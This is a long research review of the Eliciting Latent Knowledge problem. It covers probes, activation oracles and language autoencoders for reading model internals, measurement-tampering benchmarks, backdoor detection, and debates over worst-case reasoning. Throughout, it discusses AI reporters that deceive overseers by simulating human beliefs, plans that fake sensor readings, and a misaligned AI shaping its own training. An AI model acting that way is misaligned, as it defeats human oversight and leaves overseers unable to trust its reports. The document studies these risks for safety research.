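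Because Bob's mistakes were added to a finished model, the correct answers may have been unusually easy to find. Mallen and colleagues had made most of their quirky models with a method that changes the network only slightly. When they retrained all the weights instead, the average share recovered fell only from 56% to 53%, so the small size of the change doesn't explain much of the success.

They also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without finding the right ones. A detector trained only on normal activity from Alice's easy questions could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a newer detector that measures how well trusted data can account for a model's behaviour on a new input. It scores above 0.98 at detecting *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave, even when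 attackers have disguised the activations well enough to defeat other detectors.

One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's vault into a set of computer programs. In these programs, a protector and a robber act on a list that at first contains a diamond. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". The robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the description. The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements, then try to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. Their only trusted labels come from simple programs in which nobody tampers successfully.

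One of their techniques uses cases where tampering fakes only some of the measurements. When two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody has probably tampered with them. A probe can learn to recognise these cases, and it may then also recognise tampering that fakes all three. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. The probe also did best on a set of stories about whether an AI would earn a sum of money or only deceive the auditor, though it was far from perfect.

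In another dataset, the model had to say whether code was correct or had merely passed its tests, and no technique improved on the baselines. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the techniques or the dataset caused this result. The dataset contained no failed tampering that left strong evidence. All their experiments also used fixed examples, so nothing in them was trying to evade detection.

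### Reading activations in plain English

A probe detects only the property it was built to detect, so Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in its prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?". They used about a million training examples, in which the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts and predicted the words before or after a given point. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with eight billion parameters, little enough to count easily as competitive in ARC's sense.

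One test of activation oracles uses the game Taboo. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) introduced this setup in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, training a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. Across twenty such models, activation oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the network's internals.

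In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people. The oracles were then given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models identified facts such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The open models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly. The oracles therefore recovered some information that wasn't in the prompt, but missed most of what the models could say.

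The oracles often guess wrongly and give no sign of being unsure, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also raises the possibility that an oracle reconstructs the text that produced the activations and then answers from that text. This couldn't explain the results with invented people, where the text contains only a name, but it makes many other tests hard to interpret.

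Oracles also need training questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, removed this restriction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a written explanation *z*. A second, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into an activation, *R*(*z*). Training both together reduces the average error

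‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after an initial stage that teaches the two models to work with summaries of text, and 60–80% by the end of training. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowers this share only a little, which suggests that the models aren't using English words as a private code.

The reconstructor is built from the early layers of the same network. If an explanation repeats the original text, the reconstructor can process that text again and arrive at nearly the same activation, including any part that nobody could describe, such as an alien variable. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that most of what these networks represent can be put into English.

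Bazzani and Mossing (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that repeating the context would satisfy the training objective. In their experiments, explanations became less useful for two tasks as training went on, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Other researchers have made the same complaint, including in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a similar system built by Chalnev could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple probes classified the same activations better than the system did.

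The autoencoder's explanations are still useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Automated investigators with autoencoders were also better than those without them at finding why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did.

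However, the explanations make many false claims about the text, and longer training doesn't reduce them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for general themes and then confirming any hypothesis by other means, but in ELK there may be no other means.

Bazzani and Mossing tested for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, blog posts, old books and essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. For almost every phrasing, Qwen answered better from an autoencoder's explanations of Qwen's activations than from the text. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so these facts were hardly latent in Opus.

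Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders recovered the secret word from most Taboo models but were worse than the best existing methods at detecting one kind of misalignment. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model so that the persona has direct access to the model's internal state.

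### Whether any of this reaches unfamiliar concepts

The hidden facts in these experiments are sums, secret words, favourite foods and whether a list contains a diamond. Researchers choose facts like these because they need to be able to check the answers. Mallen and colleagues say they couldn't run their tests on questions where human experts struggle, because they would have no known correct answers to measure progress against. Their "hard" questions are hard only relative to the training questions.

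This is good evidence that when a network has learnt a concept people have a word for, researchers can often find it, even if the network's output is false. It is much weaker evidence about a network that makes its predictions using variables with no human counterpart. The answer to even an ordinary question might be spread across many of these variables, and a simple probe could then fail or find the human simulator's answer instead.

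The language-switching case went a little further than the planted secrets, since nobody knew the cause until the explanations pointed to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used autoencoders to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. No one can observe such a belief directly, so they tested the method by changing the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken the belief. The signs of suspicion rose and fell as expected. But "this user is Russian" and "this is a test" are both familiar ideas, and the researchers had to understand the second one to know which changes to make.

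Burns argues that if a method never uses human labels, its success on questions people can answer is some evidence about questions they can't, because the method treats both the same. This is reasonable if the more capable model stores its extra knowledge in the same way, but the argument gives no reason to think that it will.

Language models are also a good place to look for human concepts, because they learn from what people write. Christiano was particularly interested in whether Burns's approach would work on systems that play Go, which can become superhuman without training on any text. None of the experiments described here used a Go-playing system.

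## Whether security reasoning applies when no adversary chooses the model's concepts

People who doubt ARC's requirement often object that alien ontologies are far-fetched. The strength of that objection depends on why ARC assumes the worst. In December 2021 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, distinguished several reasons for worst-case thinking that he believed his field often confused. Some are reasons to expect things to go badly, while others only justify preparing for bad cases.

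### Preparing for cases that may never come up

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does. This assumption keeps the problem simple, and a method that defeats such an eavesdropper also works in every milder situation. If cryptographers can't find such a method, they learn that people must keep eavesdroppers out in some other way.

ARC's own argument for generality is closest to this reason. It supports designing for alien ontologies even if they are unlikely, so evidence that networks usually learn human-like concepts wouldn't refute it, though a proof that no competitive method can handle every ontology would.

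The comparison with cryptography is imperfect, because cryptographers can say exactly what their eavesdropper sees. They usually also limit the eavesdropper's assumed computing power, since very few useful ciphers would be secure otherwise. Nobody has defined an "arbitrarily strange" ontology as precisely. In *My research methodology*, Christiano accepts that a theorist can fully specify a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, while nobody can fully specify a story about the world. He thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because theorists rarely need the whole graph.

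Another reason to prepare for bad cases is that effort may achieve more there. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as researchers make progress. The gain from a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 25 times larger at 50% than at 1% or 99%. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a project with odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against it. Improving those odds fivefold leaves them at a still hopeless 200,000 to 1. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

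By this argument, researchers who expect AI to go well should work on cases harder than they expect, which might include alien ontologies, and pessimists should work on easier cases. The argument would fail if alien ontologies were so hard to handle that extra work barely changed the odds. It would also be weaker if many people were already working on them, as one reader of Shlegeris's list pointed out.

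Shlegeris also considers failures that are individually unlikely but numerous. He doubts that a terrorist will join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but he can imagine perhaps 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. An engineer who replied to him had worked at a mortgage company whose software relied on a dozen outside services. If each service works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve are working at once only 54% of the time.

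This is a good reason for some researchers to work on alien ontologies, but a weaker reason to reject every method that can't handle them, because the effort needed to handle them might instead remove several other risks. Alien ontologies would deserve lower priority if evidence showed that they were much rarer than the other failures or took much more work to prepare for.

### One draw from training

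Shlegeris had confused two reasons for expecting things to go badly. One is that most of the available options are bad. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, for instance, have argued that training can produce a deceptive AI in more ways than it can produce a reliably well-intentioned one. The other is that somebody is searching for the bad options. If ten clever people check the proposals of an AI that wants to harm them, the AI will look for a harmful proposal that they would miss, however rare such proposals are.

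No adversary chooses which model gradient descent produces, so Shlegeris concludes that it matters how common bad models are among those it might produce, not whether any exist. Let *f* be the fraction of trainable models that defeat a safety method, weighting each model by how likely training is to produce it. If developers train one model, the risk is *f*. For example, if one model in 1,000 has an ontology that the method can't handle, the risk is 0.1%.

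ARC's breaker shows that a bad ontology is possible, which is almost no evidence about *f*. Counting possible ontologies wouldn't help much either. A commenter on *My research methodology* observed that most possible bridges would fall down, but that betting on newly finished bridges to stand would reliably win money. Engineers don't pick designs at random, and neither does gradient descent. Another commenter replied that the bet relies on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI. So the claim that most possible ontologies are bad supports designing for alien ontologies only if training often produces them.

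Even a small *f* can be too large when developers train many models. If they train 1,000 and *f* is 0.1%, the chance that at least one defeats the method is 63%, assuming independent runs. The true figure could be much lower, because real runs share data and methods, so their ontologies may well be similar. The acceptable *f* also depends on the harm, since a 0.1% chance of human extinction is much harder to accept than a 0.1% chance of a broken chatbot.

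### Many searched plans

Training settles the ontology of the vault's predictor, but a search procedure then tries many plans on that predictor. If the reporter is wrong about a fraction *q* of plans, and the search covers *N* independent plans, the chance that the reporter is wrong about at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If a reporter errs on one plan in 10,000 and a search covers 100,000 plans, the chance that the search meets at least one error is about 99.995%, and it would meet ten on average.

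The calculation assumes that errors on different plans are independent. But a reporter that misses one way of corrupting the camera's memory will probably miss many variations of it. If the 100,000 plans fell into 1,000 groups, and the reporter were either right or wrong about a whole group, the chance of at least one error would drop to 9.5%.

The error must also make a bad plan look good. A reporter that wrongly detects tampering only causes the owner to reject a safe plan. If one error in 100 hid tampering in an attractive plan, the chance of encountering such an error would be 9.5% with independent plans and about 0.1% with the 1,000 groups. These figures are for a random sample of plans, but a real search concentrates on plans with high scores, and dangerous errors may be more common among them.

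Finally, the search has to choose the bad plan. According to *My research methodology*, this could happen because a fiction can look much better than any future that is actually possible. For instance, an AI designing a computing cluster might corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance, and no honestly measured design could match the false results. The vault case is less clear, since a safe diamond and a perfect fake produce the same footage. If thousands of safe plans tie with one that fakes the footage, the search will probably pick a safe plan.

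Even a slight advantage for the fake could change that. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives an example. Among a million random numbers between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499 will almost certainly be close to 1, while the one furthest from 0.501 will almost certainly be close to 0. With only ten numbers, changing the target from 0.499 to 0.501 would make little difference. A tiny scoring error in favour of fakes can likewise make a strong search almost certain to choose one.

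One reader objected that whether security reasoning applies depends on the problem. Rare and strange cases matter if they score best, or if somebody can exploit a method that ignores them. Otherwise it is as safe for a search to leave them out as it is for rocket engineers to ignore gravitational waves. The vault meets the first condition only if some plan that fools the reporter outscores the safe plans, which is plausible but not certain.

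Search over plans is a strong reason to want a reporter that is right about almost every plan. It is a much weaker reason to want a method that works for every *ontology*, because the search doesn't choose the ontology. But it does affect how many ontologies count as dangerous. A slight mismatch that causes one error in 10,000 would pass any ordinary test but could still make the method fail once a search begins, so *f* may be much larger than the fraction of models with truly alien concepts.

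This argument would fail if someone showed, for example, that the reporter has no dangerous errors, or that any such errors are too hard for the search to find. Developers could also limit the search, though this would produce worse plans.

### Removing an assumption

Yudkowsky also thinks that search, more than hostility, makes security hard. He wrote the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded. In it, a security expert imagines a program that accepts about 10^2400 inputs and misbehaves on 10^100 of them. Testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one.

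Yudkowsky distinguishes security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer with ordinary paranoia might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key. But a thief who can read the file can probably find the key too, and hiding seven keys instead of one would add little. A designer with security mindset avoids relying on the assumption that nobody can read the file, and stores only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble. When a user types a password, the computer scrambles it the same way and compares the result with the stored hash.

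He applies the same idea to an AI that might improve itself overnight. When someone told him that very fast improvement seemed unlikely, he answered that developers shouldn't have to guess. They could make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, which would be safe however fast it improved.

ARC's requirement has a similar purpose, since a method that works for any ontology would save developers from guessing which one their model will have. But hashing could solve the password problem because it had already been invented, and ARC has no equivalent method. Yudkowsky himself says that two true assumptions are better than one false one. If a model uses mostly human concepts and researchers can check this, a method that relies on it may be safer than a supposedly universal method with a hidden flaw.

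He also says nobody should run a search that will hurt them if it finds something. The vault runs such a search whenever the reporter has a dangerous error, so his advice is a reason to change the design rather than rely on ELK to produce a better reporter.

He also expects security to require substantial sacrifices. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* estimates that making a new kind of system robust adds at least two years or 50% to its development time, whichever is less. The dialogue notes that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does. ARC, by contrast, wants a competitive method, one that needs little extra computation. Computation is different from development time, but if AI resembles operating systems in this respect, ARC is asking for security with unusually little sacrifice. The same dialogue accepts that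 fixing bugs as they appear is often the better choice when a failure can't destroy anything important.

### Whether machine learning resembles computer security

In *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Swapping two nearby layers of a transformer does little damage, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Researchers can also join parts of different networks without retraining them, or give a network a new skill by adding the weight changes from an earlier round of training. Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank may make the rocket explode, but doubling a network's size usually works and often makes the network more robust.

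These examples are good evidence that networks tolerate changes that nobody chose in order to break them, but weaker evidence about changes that somebody searched for, since Yudkowsky's imaginary program also tolerates random inputs.

Pope mainly argues that gradient descent, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn to avoid it. But a training technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will go on doing so, which Pope considers very close to a full solution. Shlegeris makes the same point about *f*. It is correct for a single draw from training, and it counts against treating the choice of ontology as an attack.

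A critic of Pope's essay replied that training can still push models in a harmful direction without an adversary. If human evaluators systematically prefer outputs that only look good, training will favour models that produce them, regardless of what those models would otherwise tend to learn. In ELK, labelling mistakes similarly favour the human simulator, which is a dishonest reporter, but they don't make the predictor's ontology any stranger.

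Pope agrees that deployed models face real attacks. When he wrote, ChatGPT behaved well in most ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever prompter. He points out that the user, not the model, was trying to break the model's rules. Enough pain or exhaustion could also make any person act badly, but people try to avoid such situations. Pope thinks it would be easier for developers to train an AI to avoid inputs that would corrupt its values than to make it immune to all of them.

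That might help with an AI that cares about the diamond and doesn't want to fool its own reporter, but not with the vault as ARC describes it, where the search procedure has no values and keeps the plan with the best score. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what kind of system developers build. A planner that avoids exploiting the reporter's errors doesn't need as accurate a reporter, but developers must first have a way to train such a planner and to tell whether they have succeeded.

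Pope also concedes that a sufficiently bad failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI. His aim is to avoid creating one, and he notes that an AI that doesn't exist yet can't sabotage today's research. Once it existed, it might try to influence its own further training, including how it stores what it knows. Its ontology could then reflect an adversary's choices, so worst-case reasoning would apply to the ontology as well as to the AI's plans.

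### Worst case, average case and a chosen quantile

Let *S*(*m*, *x*) be how well method *m* does on model *x*. For any method,

min over *x* of *S*(*m*, *x*) ≤ average over *x* of *S*(*m*, *x*)

because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. If a method's worst result is acceptable, its average must be acceptable too. The reverse doesn't hold. A method that scores 1 on 999 equally likely models and 0 on the last has an average of 0.999 and a worst case of 0.

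An average-case standard can account for disasters. If the one failure counted as −1,000,000 instead of 0, the average would fall to about −999 and the method would be unacceptable. Someone who gives rare catastrophes enough weight can therefore reject a risky method without requiring it to succeed on every possible model.

A *quantile* standard lies between the two. A method meets it by working on, say, 99% of the models that training might produce, even if it fails on the worst 1%. Engineers who run websites use a similar standard when they measure the time within which 99% of requests get a response.

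For ELK, developers could set one tolerance for failures across models and a much stricter one for errors across plans. To keep the chance of any error below 1% across 100,000 independent plans, a reporter could err on no more than about one plan in ten million. The tolerance for models would depend on how much harm a failure could do and how many models developers expected to train. It might be 1% or one in a million, whereas ARC's requirement effectively sets it at zero.

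A quantile requires a probability distribution, but nobody knows how likely future training is to produce each ontology. If a method worked on the models from about 300 independent training runs, that would give 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of models. But the result would apply only to models trained in the same way, and repeating the largest training runs 300 times would be far too expensive.

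Estimating rare failures across inputs is more practical. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a developer who expects a million queries has to worry about the worst one in a million. The method measures how likely each query in a small test set is to produce a harmful behaviour. It then fits a line to the ten highest probabilities, on suitable logarithmic scales, and extends it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. Because the fit uses only ten results, the forecast is sensitive to which queries were in the test set, and that set may be too small to reveal the most extreme behaviour.

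A forecast like this applies to queries drawn in the same way as the test queries. A search that steers towards the reporter's errors could find them far sooner than the forecast suggests. Researchers would also have to recognise the errors to count them, and they can do that only for plans they can check.

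## How much of the difficulty depends on unfamiliar concepts

Researchers who expect predictors to use human concepts could mostly ignore alien ontologies if such predictors were easy to question. But if they were nearly as hard to question as predictors that use alien concepts, evidence that networks learn human concepts would settle much less than it seems to.

### A proof that assumes shared concepts

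Friedl and colleagues prove their impossibility result for the friendly case. They describe the AI's situation with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net that includes a decision variable for the AI's answer and a utility variable for its reward in training. Arrows into the decision show what the AI can observe when it answers. No arrow can run directly to the reward from a variable that the developers can't observe.

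Friedl and colleagues use one diagram to describe the real world and another to describe what the AI believes about it. They assume that both diagrams contain the same variables, that the AI is never wrong about what it observes, and that every question names exactly one variable. These assumptions set ontology mismatch aside. They aren't sure how to define the problem without them, because it's unclear what an honest answer would be if a question named something that matched nothing in the AI's model.

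Even when an AI and a human share the same variables, the AI can know more. In one example, a drone streams its camera footage and laser distance measurements to a human, so both have the same data. Both also have variables for the shapes and sizes of nearby objects. But the human can't interpret the laser data, so the drone may estimate those shapes and sizes much better.

An answer is honest if it gives the value the AI thinks most likely, and truthful if it gives the real value. A football referee who repeats a mistaken call from linesmen he trusts is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for an AI that is capable enough and observes enough to work out the truth. Developers could therefore train such an AI to be honest by rewarding true answers, if they could always tell which answers were true.

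In practice, an evaluator rewards the answers that match its own best guess. Suppose an AI judges whether code is correct, and its evaluator, an engineer, always overlooks a kind of bug that appears in 2% of the training examples. An AI that reports every bug it finds will agree with the engineer at most 98% of the time, while an AI that predicts the engineer's verdict can agree 100% of the time. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the AI can't predict them and may still earn the most reward by answering honestly.

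Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would miss subtler bugs that somebody later plants on purpose. An AI that judges the code itself and one that predicts the engineer's verdict then earn the same reward in training, as the direct translator and the human simulator do in the vault. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the AI that predicts the engineer if the training strategy is "indifferent between robustly capable agents". A robustly capable agent is one that earns the highest expected reward in every kind of situation that training covers.

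### What the proof leaves open

A strategy is "indifferent" between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them. A strategy that rejects every AI below some level of ability isn't indifferent between an AI above that level and one below it. But rejecting weak AIs wouldn't help with the code example, because both AIs in it do equally well in training.

A training procedure's *inductive bias* might help. This is its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, such as simple ones over complicated ones. If developers knew that their procedure favoured the honest AI strongly enough, it wouldn't be indifferent, and the theorem wouldn't apply. They could also look inside the network and reward it for *how* it reached an answer, since two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. Friedl and colleagues suggest research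 on this kind of feedback.

Gradient descent may already favour honest AIs without anyone knowing it. The theorem would still apply, because it depends on what the developers know. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't estimate how often training would produce a dishonest AI, so someone can accept the proof and still expect training to usually produce an honest one.

The Alignment Research Center already suspected in 2022 that better data wouldn't be enough, and told entrants for its prizes that they would probably need to penalise something about the model's structure as well as its behaviour. The theorem supports this suspicion without assuming that the model uses unfamiliar concepts, so critics who reject the worst-case requirement still have to address the theorem.

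The result about predictable mistakes is less worrying in practice because it applies only to an AI that earns the highest possible reward and whose answers affect nothing except that reward. Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method that favours the honest reporter when the labels are perfect would still favour it if few enough labels were wrong. For example, if the honest reporter needed only 10,000 examples to learn its task, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. To reduce mistakes, they would penalise only answers that people confidently judged wrong, and train an AI critic to point out how those judgments might be mistaken.

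### How strange concepts defeat simple penalties

ARC therefore looked for an inductive bias that favours the direct translator, which reports honestly, over the human simulator. A penalty on complexity might do this, because the human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while the direct translator only has to specify where to find each human concept in the predictor. A penalty on computation might also work. The human simulator has to reason through that whole model to answer even one question, whereas the translator may only need to look up the answer.

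Both advantages shrink as the predictor's concepts differ more from human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding layers between the two, so that a person thinks about people in a room while the predictor works with solid objects, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each layer makes the translator's task harder, as larger objects did in the Game of Life, without changing the human simulator's.

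Some invented numbers show where the translator loses its advantage. Suppose the human simulator always takes 10 million bits to describe and 10 million steps to answer a question. The translator needs 1,000 bits to locate the right variable, plus a 3-million-bit dictionary for each layer. With *k* layers, its length in bits is

1,000 + 3,000,000*k*

Suppose also that each variable depends on 1,000 variables in the layer below, and that the translator takes one step to read each variable in the lowest layer. The translator then needs 1,000<sup>*k*</sup> steps.

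| Layers between the ontologies | Translator's length (bits) | Translator's steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 3,001,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,001,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 9,001,000 | 1 billion |
| 4 | 12,001,000 | 1 trillion |

The translator becomes slower than the human simulator at the third layer (the exact crossing point is about 2.3 layers) and longer at the fourth (about 3.3). Beyond these points, the penalties push training towards the dishonest reporter.

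ARC also considers training a separate reporter for each kind of question, each of which would need only part of the dictionary. If that reduced the dictionary to 300,000 bits per layer, the translator would stay shorter than the human simulator up to 33 layers. Physics may not have that many useful layers. Christiano and colleagues admit that their example isn't particularly realistic and can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other kinds of mismatch could also make translation complicated, and that translation may already be complicated for existing networks. This is plausible, but the case against the complexity penalty then depends on mismatches that nobody can describe precisely.

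The penalty on computation is more promising because the translator may be able to reuse the results of the predictor's reasoning instead of starting from the lowest layer. The human simulator may also need far more steps if the questions are hard. If each question took the simulator 10 billion steps, the translator in the example would still be faster at three layers.

Developers would therefore want training questions that are hard to work out from the footage but easy to look up in the predictor. An encrypted message wouldn't work, because the predictor can't decrypt it either. ARC hasn't found a reliable source of such questions but hasn't ruled one out.

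Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that give inconsistent answers. If a reporter mentions tampering when it is obvious, but not in a nearly identical case where it is hidden, it is probably simulating a human. To avoid the penalty, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its story consistent across many cases, which might take more work than telling the truth. But the amount of work depends mostly on which inconsistencies people can notice, so if the predictor is large and strange enough, lying consistently could again take less work than translating.

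In ARC's example, the dishonest reporter uses a model only twice the size of the human's net to find inconsistencies, while the predictor is a trillion times the size of that net. One reader expected such a small model to miss most of the differences between the predictor and the human. ARC replied that a rough idea of the largest differences would be enough to remove most of the patterns that people would find suspicious. Nobody has shown which is right.

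### When the predictor also knows what people believe

A friendly ontology may be less safe than it looks in the table. With no layers, the translator there is 10,000 times shorter than the human simulator, but this assumes that the human simulator has to include its own model of people. A predictor that shares human concepts may already have a variable for what somebody believes, which the human simulator could use instead.

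Suppose the predictor has one variable for "the diamond is in the room" and another for "the owner thinks the diamond is in the room". A reporter could find either one with about 1,000 bits and read it in a single step, so penalising complexity or computation time would not favour the honest answer. Christiano and colleagues similarly warn that a reporter sharing parameters with the predictor might be biased towards imitating people.

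How likely a predictor is to represent human beliefs depends on its training data. Representing the owner's beliefs would do little to help a predictor trained on footage of an empty vault. It would help more if the footage showed thieves who plan around what the owner will notice, and more still for a language model, because people constantly write about what they and others believe. So the models most likely to share human concepts are also among the most likely to make the human simulator easy to implement. Burns's proposal to find the features for the model's beliefs and for human beliefs, then test them on questions that nobody can answer, would address this problem directly, if it worked.

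ARC also considered penalising reporters that rely on results from late in the predictor's computation. This penalty, too, can fail even when every concept is familiar. The idea behind it was that the human simulator needs the final footage to know what a person would believe, and the predictor works out that footage last. The translator can stop earlier, as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is.

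But suppose a robber rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if he's sure that nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can infer that the owner will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can infer either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so, and this penalty would then favour a dishonest reporter.

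The story involves only cameras, robbers and beliefs. It assumes the predictor is so large that each extra step of reasoning takes a lot of computation, but a very large model can still use familiar concepts.

### How much ARC attributes to the mismatch

The Alignment Research Center wrote in its prize announcement that all its counterexamples were based on an ontology mismatch. A commenter asked whether any of its strategies therefore worked perfectly when the predictor had a concept of the diamond being in the room. If one did, that would have been a strong result, and if none did, something besides the mismatch had to be causing failures.

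ARC replied that the early counterexamples in its report weren't only about ontology mismatch, but that everything after the section introducing mismatch was only about that. It didn't name a strategy that works perfectly in the friendly case. The 2026 theorem partly answers the question by showing that no strategy that is indifferent in the sense above can guarantee honesty, even with shared concepts. Penalties on complexity or computation might work in the friendly case, but only if the predictor doesn't also make human beliefs easy to look up.

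ARC also explained that an AI may still understand a human concept despite a mismatch. It assumes that a correct translation exists and that a capable AI could find it fairly easily if training rewarded it for doing so. A physicist, for instance, can think about quantum mechanics and still talk about tables. The danger is that training rewards the human simulator instead of the honest translation. A useful measure of strangeness would therefore be how much harder it is to produce an honest translation than a dishonest answer, since a network with very odd concepts could still be easy to translate.

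One reader suggested rewarding the predictor during training for having concepts that people can recognise. ARC objected that this might make the predictor less accurate, so that a developer who skipped the step would have a better model. ARC would rather spend more on the reporter. If training the reporter cost 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's budget would add only another 10% of the predictor's training cost.

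Christiano and colleagues tentatively divide ELK into two main difficulties. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding the correspondence between the human's net and a predictor's unfamiliar one. *Learned optimisation* covers predictors that do something more complicated, such as pursuing their own goals or learning as they run. ARC had a rough plan for these predictors, but couldn't judge it without a clearer picture of ontology identification, so it couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

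Neither figure measures how much harder unfamiliar concepts make the problem, because ontology identification also includes getting training to produce the honest reporter when the correspondence is simple. Christiano and colleagues are sceptical of studying one of the two difficulties by assuming the other is solved, since this may miss something important between them. That concern is serious for a method that works only with shared concepts, but it matters less for the impossibility theorem, because unfamiliar concepts are unlikely to make honesty easier to guarantee.

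Critics of ARC's requirement therefore need both evidence that networks learn human concepts and a reason to expect training to produce a reporter that states what the predictor believes, rather than what it predicts people will believe. Evidence of familiar concepts would still help them, because favoring simple or fast reporters would then be more likely to select an honest one. ARC can't rely on this, since its method has to work for predictors in which the honest reporter is both more complex and slower than the dishonest one.

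## Reasons to expect models to form human-like concepts

There are two reasons to expect a network to learn concepts that people would recognise. One is that a model trained on human writing or human labels picks up the concepts people used to produce them. The other is that the structure of the world leads any good learner to certain concepts, whoever made its data. Today's language models would learn human concepts for either reason, so the two are easy to confuse. Only the second would apply to a model trained on something other than human output, such as the camera footage in ARC's vault.

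### Concepts that come with the data

Someone writing about a burglary has the idea of a burglar in mind, and that idea affects many of the words they choose. A model that infers that the text involves a burglar can therefore predict later words better.

In *Elementary condensation* (2026), Kirchner trained a tiny language model on a toy dataset of three-word sequences. A fair coin picks each sequence's topic, animals or tools, and each word is drawn at random from that topic's two words ("cat" and "dog", or "hammer" and "saw"). A simple probe could read the topic from the model's activations every time. This was an easy case, because any one of the words identifies the topic.

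Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) treat all text this way, as the product of hidden variables that stand for concepts people can understand. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) contains a theorem about models trained to predict the next word of such text. If *x* is the text so far and *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the concepts behind it, the model's activations *f*(*x*) are approximately

*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** · [log P(*z*₁ | *x*), log P(*z*₂ | *x*), …] + **b**

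where **A** is a fixed matrix and **b** a fixed vector. Each activation is then a weighted sum of how probable the text makes each value of each concept. The theorem needs the possible next words to be varied enough to separate the concepts' effects. It also needs the text so far to leave almost no doubt about what the concepts' values are.

If these assumptions hold, the model represents human concepts in a form that a simple probe might find, much as Burns hoped a probe could find truth. But the theorem shows only that a model recovers whatever variables produced the text. We still have to assume that those variables are human concepts, which is less plausible for a table of weather readings than for a novel. Even in a novel, a sentence about a diamond comes from what the writer believes or imagines about the diamond. A model that inherits the writer's concepts may represent those beliefs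 more readily than the facts about the diamond.

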